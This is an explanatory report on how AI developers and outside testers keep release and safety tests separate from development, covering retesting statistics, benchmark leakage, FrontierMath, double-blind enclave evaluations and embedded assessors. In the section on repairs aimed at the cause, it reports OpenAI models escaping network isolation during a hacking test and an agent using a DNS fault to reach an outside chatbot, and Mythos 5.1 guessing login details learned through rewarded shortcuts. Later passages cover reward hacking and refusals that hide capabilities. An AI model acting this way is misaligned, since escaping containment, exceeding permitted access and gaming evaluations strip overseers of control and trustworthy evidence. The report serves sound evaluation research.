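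Even if private benchmarks do saturate as fast as public ones, the cause may not be leaks. Models may have learned to do the task. The leading models did about as well on newly written school arithmetic problems as on the published ones, so a private arithmetic test would have saturated too. Models can also bunch together at a low score because none of them can do the harder items. Or developers may have learned the format and worked to raise the reported scores. Akhtar and colleagues say their results are consistent with this last explanation, but their analysis can't identify the cause.

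Comparing public and hidden items from the same source can help distinguish progress from leakage. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a public validation part, a hidden test part and a reserve. Thirteen models ranked almost identically on the first two parts. If a new model does much better on the public part than on the hidden one, it was probably trained on the public items. But this check can't detect whether a developer has prepared the model for the general style of the questions, because that raises both scores.

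Saturation is a bigger problem for ranking models than for deciding whether to release one. If every model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests in a private test, the test can't show which model is safest. It can still show that a model meets a 95% standard for requests of that kind, as long as its developers haven't been trying to raise its score.

### Secret tests that measure the wrong thing

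A secret test may also measure something other than what users need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this possibility in a simulated market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Language models played the companies, funders and regulator over 40 monthly rounds. The researchers compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched most closely.

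When all the benchmarks were private instead of public, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on ten of them and widened on three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. The gap widened on the same three in all ten runs. A version that used simple rules instead of language models gave nearly the same pattern.

The explanation is that the researchers assumed a private test would weight abilities somewhat differently from its public version. Suppose a model scores 50 for medical knowledge and 80 for reasoning, and doctors need a mix of 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning. A public test with those weights gives the model 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the model scores 65, although it is no more useful to doctors.

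This change of weights produced almost all of the simulation's effect. When the researchers made the benchmarks private but kept the weights the same, the consistent pattern disappeared. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about the usual reason for secrecy, which is to stop developers from targeting a test. Its results also depend on weights that the researchers chose, and it leaves out companies' internal release tests. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions.

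The hypothesis still matters for release decisions because secrecy makes this kind of error harder to notice. Doctors could read a public clinical test and object that it requires too little medical knowledge. With a private test, they have to trust the people who wrote it, unless the testers let independent experts examine the items.

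## Fixing a model after a failed release test and testing it again

Suppose a company has kept a release test of 300 dangerous prompts secret from its engineers, and the finished model answers six of them by explaining how to make a nerve agent. The company should clearly fix this, and its engineers need to read the six conversations to do so. But once they act on what they read, the test is no longer held out. This is the hardest case for keeping formative and summative uses apart, because safety seems to require mixing them.

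### The case for using one test for both

A company that knows about such a fault has a duty to repair it, and it can do so while keeping the two uses separate. However, it can't count the old test as evidence about the repaired model. The 300 prompts become development material, as the spam filter's test emails did once the developer had studied the errors, and the release decision needs new prompts. Similarly, the English teachers had pupils revise from old papers, but the final exam had different questions.

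A better argument for reusing test prompts is that they are expensive to replace. Few people can write realistic prompts about nerve agents and judge the answers, and a company that retired 300 expert-written prompts after every failure would soon run out of new ones. Developers already economise on expensive tests. For models that don't advance the frontier of capability, Anthropic may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

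A company can plan for this cost by having its experts write 900 prompts at the outset, sealing them in three sets of 300, and opening a new set only after a repair. Each test is then less precise, because a clean result on 300 prompts shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, whereas a clean result on all 900 would show that it is probably below about 0.3%. The company can't save money by dropping the six failed prompts and reusing the other 294, even if the engineers have never seen them, because the old model already handled those 294 safely, which makes them easier than a fresh sample.

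Engineers also learn faster if they see every failure immediately, which is a reason to give them plenty of development tests, including some that experts write to the same specification as the release test. They can have the release test too, as soon as the managers have used it. This only delays the information, though the delay hurts most when a launch date is close.

If testers tell engineers only that the model failed, the engineers may guess wrongly about the reason, and users may later find the same fault. Testers should therefore report dangerous failures in full, even though they will then need a new test for the fixed model. Telling engineers only the general topic would keep the prompts usable a little longer, but this is hard to justify when the model is giving out instructions for making weapons.

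Engineers can sometimes reuse the same test items after fixing a failure. If a filter has to block requests that name any of 60 controlled chemicals, they can fix the gaps and check all 60 names again, because the list is the whole standard. Few safety standards can be listed in full like this, since most concern requests that nobody has written down yet.

### Six failures in 300 prompts

If a model fails on a fraction p of all prompts of a certain kind, the chance that it handles all 300 fresh ones safely is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, this chance is 4.9%. A manager who sees no failures on 300 fresh prompts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures on n fresh prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts.

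The model in the example failed on six of the 300 prompts, or 2%, and its true failure rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%. Suppose the engineers add those six prompts to the training data with refusals as the correct answers, and the model learns to refuse these six and nothing else. It still fails on 2% of other prompts. The model will pass if the company reruns the same 300 prompts, but it would have a 0.2% chance of passing on 300 new ones.

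Like an ordinary confidence interval, the 1% bound no longer holds once someone has used the prompts to change the model, so it doesn't apply to the rerun.

The rerun is still worth doing before the company uses new prompts. It shows whether the patch worked on the six known failures and whether it broke anything on the other 294. Programmers call this regression testing. SecureBio's second run on GPT-6.2 Astra was this kind of check, so it did not put a bound on the failure rate for requests outside the test.

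### Five attempts with fresh prompts

Repeated testing gives a bad model more chances to pass by luck, even if the prompts are new each time. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time, and after each failure the company makes a repair that changes nothing important and tests again with new prompts. The chance that the model passes at least one of five independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Nobody has cheated, but anyone who hears only about the last attempt will think the model passed a proper held-out test.

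The company can compensate by making each attempt harder to pass than the last. Suppose it requires a failure rate below 1%, and wants a model with a rate of exactly 1% to have less than a 5% chance of ever passing. It can allow that model a 2.5% chance of passing on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous chance on each later attempt. These chances add up to less than 5% however often the company tries, so it needn't fix the number of attempts in advance. Each halving adds about 69 prompts to the test, and the model must handle every prompt safely to pass.

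| Attempt | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate has passed by now, with 300 prompts each time | Prompts needed if each attempt is stricter | Chance that it has passed by now, with stricter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 368 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 437 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 505 | 4.3% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 574 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 643 | 4.8% |

Stricter tests also reject more good models. A model that fails on only 0.1% of prompts, a tenth of the 1% standard, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 prompts and a 31% chance in 368. Some good models therefore fail release tests by chance, and a company that never allowed a second attempt would discard them. A larger test that allows one failure rejects fewer good models. With 473 prompts, a pass on such a test still bounds the failure rate at 1%, but the good model passes 92% of the time, compared with 74% on the 300-prompt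 test that allows no failures.

All of this depends on the company counting every attempt, including versions it tested and dropped and tests it stopped halfway because they were going badly. Otherwise, it could call the first four attempts trial runs and report the fifth as the release test.

### Repairs aimed at the cause

Even a strict retest can mislead if the new prompts keep the old style, as with the dangerous requests disguised as fiction. Testers need to work out why the model failed and write some of the new prompts to test for that cause. If all six failures involved a user who claimed to be a doctor, the engineers may have trained the model to refuse requests from anyone who makes that claim. A useful retest would include users who claim to be police officers or safety inspectors, and real medical questions in case the model now refuses those.

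OpenAI had a similar problem with the barriers that keep its models off the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's models got past these barriers in July during a test of their hacking skills. They went through an internal service for downloading software packages and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and attack them itself, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs and evaluations.

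On 20 September an agent in training found another way out. It exploited a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours later. Repeating the July attack would probably have shown that the first hole was closed, but it would have missed the second. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers, and teams of its strongest models constantly look for new ways out. This search is much closer to a retest with fresh items. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly lists fixed tests for known risks separately from adversarial audits, which stress-test a model's alignment.

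While assessing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model had learned to take shortcuts, such as guessing login details, because some of its computer-use training exercises rewarded them. The company then examined all exercises of this type, found that about half rewarded or allowed such shortcuts, and removed those from future training until it could improve them. Only training the model to stop guessing login details would have left the cause in place, and the next model might have learned a different shortcut from the same exercises.

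A developer may also fix the product without changing the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It dealt with this mostly by changing the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai, and deferred changes in training to future models. This was a quick way to protect people who use the website. But other companies build products on the same model with their own instructions, so a good result on claude.ai after the change is not evidence about those products.

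### When a low score permits release

Tests for dangerous capabilities reverse the incentive. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. A model that scores below "High" can be deployed without these safeguards. A company that wants to release a model quickly therefore has no reason to train it for these tests, and has a reason not to try hard to draw out these capabilities.

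Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve 50% of a set of laboratory problems. With good tools and several tries at each problem, it can solve 60%. Testers who ask each question once, without tools, may get 35%. That score is 25 points too low, even though the test is completely secret and the company has not trained on it or chosen among variants. The testers may not have intended this. They may have stopped when the budget ran out and the score was below the threshold for extra safeguards.

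When a test looks for a dangerous ability, more attempts make it less likely that the ability goes undetected. If each of five independent methods has a 50% chance of drawing it out, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. The company must then act on the highest score, whereas on a refusal test, where a high score is reassuring, it should not act on the highest of several. In both cases, as long as the model hasn't changed, the most worrying result stands unless someone finds an error in it.

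OpenAI seems to have followed this rule with Astra. It had first said that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI then ran additional evaluations and concluded that Astra did reach that level, the first of its models to do so. This was the more burdensome conclusion because it required stronger safeguards. The case is reassuring about Astra, but it can't show how often companies stop testing after a low score.

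If a model scores high on a test for a dangerous capability and engineers respond by teaching it to refuse, its next score will fall even though it still has the knowledge. A retest should therefore use a helpful-only version of the model and at least as much effort as the first test. In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to explain how they checked for refusals that hide what a model can do. It also asks about reward hacking, which can make the score too high.

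Developers have less to gain from a low score if they apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It admits this is hard to establish, but considers the exact answer less important because the protections are already in place.

That doesn't settle whether Opus 5 reaches the higher threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapons. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic placed it below the threshold because other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was the stronger model. A month earlier, Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 below this threshold, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The conclusion about Opus 5 thus depends on an earlier conclusion that was itself uncertain. Each new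 model could be judged acceptable because it resembles the last, so an occasional full investigation is worthwhile even when nobody expects it to change the answer.

### What developers disclose about repeated testing

Testing several snapshots and considering the trend, as Anthropic does, can keep a developer from being misled by a lucky result. Suppose a company tests each of five successive snapshots on 50 fresh prompts and finds 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0 failures. If training didn't change the failure rate between snapshots, the best estimate of that rate is 4 in 250, or 1.6%. A model with that failure rate has a 45% chance of no failures on 50 prompts, so someone who sees all five results has little reason to think the last snapshot is better than the others.

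The trend is less helpful if engineers used the earlier results to change the training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, objects to a process in which a developer runs the same evaluations on many snapshots, uses the results to guide training, and seems to stop when enough of the tests pass. This process ensures that any released model will mostly pass, so passing is weak evidence that the model is aligned.

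The stopping rule is nostalgebraist's inference, and developers do release models with known faults, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's responses about self-harm. But the objection doesn't depend on a strict rule. Anthropic acknowledges that it uses its risk assessments in deciding how to continue training, so some of the results have a formative use. How much this weakens the final evidence depends on which tests the engineers acted on and how closely the last tests resembled them.

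Readers of the system cards can't work this out because Anthropic's account of its process leaves out how many snapshots it tests, whether each one gets new items, and what the engineers changed between them. Unless a card specifies otherwise, the results come from the final snapshot. One exception is the card for Mythos Preview, which describes some troubling actions by early internal versions. Anthropic deserves credit for including these failures, since reporting only on the repaired model would have left them out.

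Outside testers may also see a version that differs from the one the public gets. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked for several months on snapshots of GPT-4o, an older model, at different stages of training and safety work. Testing snapshots is a good way to find faults early, but somebody still has to repeat the attacks on the released model.

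OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews the alerts its monitoring raised while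 staff used the model.

These stages produce different kinds of evidence, so it is harder for engineers to satisfy them all by working on one test. The Codex records can also supply new test items cheaply, which partly answers the argument from cost, although ordinary programming sessions rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Real use by staff is an even stronger check, as long as somebody looks at the alerts before the engineers retrain the model to remove the problem.

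But the reviews have the same weakness as a single test if a company can keep trying. If each of the two reviews wrongly passed 10% of bad models, independently of the other, only 1% would reach the public. With five attempts at each review and no real improvement in between, 17% would. The detailed summary by 日本時事新聞 mentions no limit on attempts and no requirement that a repaired model face new tests. OpenAI promises to investigate breaches of its safeguards and to disclose them where possible and appropriate. That covers incidents such as the one in September, but a model can fail an internal review and pass the next one without any breach.

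A company could record the attempts in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as something to work towards. A useful entry would list each version tested, the items used, the failures, the repair and whether the next test was new, so that a manager could do the calculations above in a few minutes.

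Some outsiders may soon see such records at OpenAI. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will start a six-week pilot there in early December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will be able to read safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. These might let them reconstruct how often OpenAI tested a model and what it changed. The agreement doesn't let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may not learn about a model that failed and was never released.

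## How developers and outside testers keep release tests separate

Fresh prompts are useful for a retest only if someone has kept them from the engineers. Google gives this job to a separate team. In its advice to people who build products on its models, Google distinguishes "development evaluations", which it uses to improve a model, from "assurance evaluations", which it uses for governance and review.

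Google runs development evaluations throughout training to see how far the model is from its launch criteria and whether a fix has worked. These evaluations include published benchmarks and hostile requests aimed at particular policies. A group outside the model team runs assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. The datasets are strictly controlled, and only "high-level insights" go back into training. These tests cover Google's content policies and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

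Scriven also wanted different people in the two roles, but Google goes further by keeping the questions from the engineers. Suppose the assurance group runs 500 prompts and the model fails on 30, of which 20 are medical questions in Hindi. If the group handed over the 30 conversations, the engineers could train the model on them. If it reports only that medical advice in Hindi is weak, they have to write their own examples, which makes a general improvement more likely. But they still learn where to work. After five milestones they will know where the model is weakest on this test and nothing about the areas it omits, so they may focus on what is tested, much like the teachers who moved lesson time to whatever the state tested.

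Google also warns against using test data to train "other classifiers". If developers train a product's filter for dangerous requests on the test prompts, the filter will block those prompts and the product's score will rise, even though the model hasn't changed.

### What Google's model cards report

The safety scores that Google publishes come mostly from development evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists development evaluations, human and automated red-teaming, and safety reviews before release. The list is explicitly incomplete and doesn't include assurance evaluations. In automated tests from the development phase, the rate of policy violations was 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on text prompts and 3.1 points higher on prompts with images. Google's staff checked the apparent regressions by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms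 or not serious.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the card for a model released that May, follows the same pattern. Violations on text prompts fell by 3.9 points compared with Gemini 3 Flash. Readers can't tell how much of either improvement would show up on prompts the engineers hadn't used to guide their work. Google may know this from its assurance evaluations, but the cards don't include those figures.

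Human red-teaming is the closest thing to an assurance evaluation in these cards. The red-teamers work outside the model team and give that team only high-level findings. Google reports that both models met its launch thresholds for child safety but does not give the thresholds or the scores.

The cards offer a partial answer to the conflict Neal described between preventing coaching and comparing scores from year to year. Google updates its prompts and warns that new results aren't comparable with those in earlier cards, so it reports each new model's results relative to an older model's. A company can run last year's model on the new prompts, which a school can't do with last year's fifth-graders. The comparison is fair as long as engineers haven't used those prompts to improve only the newer model.

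### Published benchmarks in company safety testing

The Gemini 3.5 Flash card compares models on published benchmarks for programming and reasoning but relies on internal tests for safety. A small interview study suggests that other companies also prefer internal safety tests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Those four needed safety evaluations for important decisions, but the evaluations they described relied on red-teaming, records of real use and user feedback rather than published benchmarks.

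Participants often didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One put his online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers adopted it. Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. The fifth updates his regularly and estimates an expiry date for each dataset, because he thinks a prompt is valid only until someone shares it.

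Five interviews can't establish how common this is, especially since Li and colleagues recruited mostly through their own contacts and social media. The participants were also describing safety evaluations of deployed systems, which may differ from the tests a company runs before release. If release testing is similar, companies avoid the contamination that affects public benchmarks, but outsiders can't check the results. One participant described internal testing as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts". Adapting a test to a model's failures helps find new faults, but if the test is also used to support a release decision, part of it needs to be kept separate and unchanged.

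### Practice sets and official sets

Benchmark organisations can keep release tests separate by writing two sets of prompts. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Developers can work with the practice prompts, while MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden and uses them for grading. When the benchmark came out, the consortium's president, Peter Mattson, said he hoped it would help developers improve their systems and show companies how safe the systems they use are (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Having separate prompts allows AILuminate to serve both purposes.

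Developers still know what counts as a failure on the official test, though they don't know the questions. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind among the organisations in its working group on AI risk. Working groups like this one wrote the hazard definitions and the criteria for a violation. Outside suppliers wrote the prompts under confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely with the members. It is reasonable for developers to know the criteria, since they could hardly meet a standard they didn't understand. But as with the Thai legal benchmark, comparing scores on the two sets would not reveal that a company had trained its model on the general style of the prompts.

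Running an official test on a closed model also makes the test less secret, because testers normally send their prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. MLCommons therefore keeps a reserve of prompts that it has never given to any model.

ARC Prize divides its evaluation puzzles into three sets according to who might have seen them. Anyone can download the public set. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models over the internet, so the model companies' servers process the puzzles. The private set is for a competition whose entries run without internet access. In ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, each set has 120 puzzles.

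A large drop in a model's score from the public to the semi-private set would suggest that the model had trained on the public puzzles. A further drop on the private set would suggest that semi-private puzzles had leaked through the servers. But ARC Prize can't run the second check on most leading models, because their developers don't hand over the weights and the private puzzles must stay offline.

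Both checks also require sets of equal difficulty, and testers can measure difficulty by having people try the items. For ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made of small games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per game tried, plus $5 per game completed. At that rate, having ten people try each of 50 new games would cost about $6,400 before bonuses. That is little for an AI company, but designing the games would cost extra, as would hiring experts to judge prompts about nerve agents.

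A benchmark with a private part can still mislead if its publisher combines the public and private results. Google DeepMind (2025) keeps a private set for FACTS, a group of tests of factual accuracy, but calculates the main score as the average of the public and private results. If the two parts count equally and a company's preparation raises only its public result, by 10 points, the main score rises by 5 points. Publishing the two results separately would show the difference.

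### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

FrontierMath is a difficult case because the company that paid for the benchmark also competes on it. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout of 50. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's role, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score.

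Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed Epoch alone would use their work. Epoch apologised and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

Epoch was still finalising the holdout when it published its clarification, after the o3 announcement, so it could not yet check o3's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an Epoch representative said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Another participant replied that Epoch should get this in writing. OpenAI staff denied both training on the problems and using them to guide o3's development.

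Even if OpenAI had promised in writing not to train on FrontierMath's problems, it could still have used the benchmark formatively by comparing many checkpoints on it. One commenter argues in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that a company can more easily hill-climb on a private benchmark if it can run it whenever it likes. Other developers did not have this option. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that most of them have access only to the twelve public samples.

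Epoch has since withheld different material from OpenAI depending on the tier. In the three easier tiers, OpenAI had all 290 non-public problems and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch withheld only the solutions to the other 53, so OpenAI could still have its own mathematicians or models work on those problems. In Tier 4, the hardest, Epoch withheld both the problems and the solutions for 20 of 48.

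Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the results of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, on the two parts:

| Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the held-out part |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. If the two parts are equally hard, the result is compatible with anything from no inflation to 25 points of it. Epoch would need about 170 held-out problems alongside the 237 to distinguish a 10-point gap from chance. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what inflation would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out part, according to Epoch AI's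 *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results give no good reason to think that OpenAI's access inflated its scores, but a holdout this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

The question now matters much less for Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revised version with 43 problems, two of them public. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, which means it missed one of the 41 private problems, so it must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI couldn't see.

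The June 2026 revision also dealt with errors in 42% of the original problems. Outside mathematicians had little chance to find these errors because only twelve problems were public. Errors in the answer key also make unequal access more serious, because a model that has seen a wrong answer gets credit for repeating it, while one that solves the problem correctly gets none.

Epoch AI has tried other arrangements for its newer problem collections. On its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, it sells access to the programs that check solutions and commits to treating every buyer alike. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no developer could have had the answers. Once solutions appear, Epoch can leave out any problem that was solved before a model's training data ended. Using unsolved problems only works where testers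 can check an answer without already knowing it. It would not help with testing refusals, where the correct behaviour is known in advance and testers have to keep the requests secret.

### A test in which neither side sees the other's material

Epoch has entered private problems into the web apps of Google and other companies, so the text has passed through the servers of even developers without special access. A tester could avoid this by running the model on her own machines, but companies rarely share their weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to misuse. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which Google DeepMind could not read the prompts and the testers could not see the model's weights.

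The test uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, wrote the software that manages the exchange. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The company prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the prompts and the code for the test.
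2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and compares it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, so the cloud provider can't forge it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to develop their code with.
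5. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection. It may black out code that contains trade secrets, but the software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it. When the enclave shuts down, the key to its memory is destroyed.

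OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two such tests. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, ran the first with prompts from AILuminate's reserve. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted them, decrypted the model's answers and graded the answers itself. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

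Trask and colleagues don't report how safely the model behaved in either test, so the pilot shows that the procedure works but not whether models score worse on secret prompts than on familiar ones. Testers could find out by running AILuminate's practice, official and reserve prompts in the same enclave. If the sets are equally hard, a lower score on the reserve prompts than on the official ones would suggest that the official prompts had leaked.

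The pilot also required more trust in Google than the ideal procedure would. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. Here, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that verified the fingerprints. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code for running the model, which was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check that it matched the published code.

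These weaknesses matter most if one suspects Google of cheating. When testers use an ordinary connection, their prompts arrive on the company's servers in readable form and could end up in training data by mistake. In the pilot, someone at Google would have had to break the company's own security on purpose to read the prompts. Using another company's cloud and verification service would reduce the remaining risk.

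No release depended on the pilot's result, because the model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from more than a year earlier. The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues still have to extend the method to the large clusters that the biggest models need. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, so the main obstacle is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. The method has advanced quickly since a 2024 trial, in which Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute tested GPT-2, a model anyone can download, on five rows of a public dataset.

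Even a perfect enclave would protect only the items and the answers, so a company that received the scores could still use them to choose among checkpoints. Testers who can't see the weights also need some assurance that the company has uploaded the model it will release. They could perhaps get this by comparing the uploaded model's answers to harmless questions with those of the public product.

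### Assessors inside the companies

Keeping prompts secret doesn't let a manager see how many versions a company tested or what it changed between tests, but someone with access to the company's records can find out. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

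In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Such assessors can be useful without keeping any test secret, because they can investigate how the company used its existing tests. For example, an assessor with access to internal messages and purchase records could discover that engineers had bought training data to match the problems a model failed, and could warn readers to discount the test result.

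Assessors who work beside the engineers for months may come to share their aims, as Scriven feared. Rotating the assessors would help, though they would have less inside knowledge. Engineers may also learn what the assessors tend to look for.

Redactions limit what the public can learn from the arrangement. After seeing internal data, METR published an assessment in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. That is still better than trusting the company's, since METR had seen the evidence and had less to gain from a favourable conclusion.

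### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to rigorous evaluations of their most powerful models. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. Using outside evaluators separates the people who build a model from some of those who judge it, but it doesn't guarantee that the test questions are new to the company's engineers.

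In the United States, companies made voluntary commitments in an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before they know what to check against. A useful standard would have auditors ask which test results engineers had acted on before the release decision.

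### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What is withheld, and from whom | What feedback returns | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's assurance evaluations | Test items, from the model team | High-level insights | Engineers learn which areas to work on, and the recent cards examined here don't give the results |
| AILuminate's official prompts | Test items, from developers | A grade | Practice prompts reveal the style, and testing a closed model exposes the items to its servers |
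| ARC Prize's three sets | Semi-private puzzles from the public, private puzzles from everyone outside | Scores | Closed models rarely face the fully private set |
| FrontierMath's holdout | Solutions to 53 problems, and 20 whole problems, from OpenAI (before the 2026 revision) | Scores on each part | Too few problems to detect moderate inflation |
| Double-blind pilot | Prompts and answers from Google, weights from the testers | Whatever the two sides agree | Google ran the cloud and the verification, and some of its code was hidden |
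| Embedded assessors | Little from the assessors, but some findings from the public | Findings, possibly before release | Closeness to the company, and redactions |
| EU code of practice | Nothing specific, but outsiders do some of the testing | Depends on the evaluator | Outsiders may reuse familiar tests, and there are exemptions |
| White House accord | Nothing specified so far | Depends on the auditor | Voluntary, and the standards come after the auditors |
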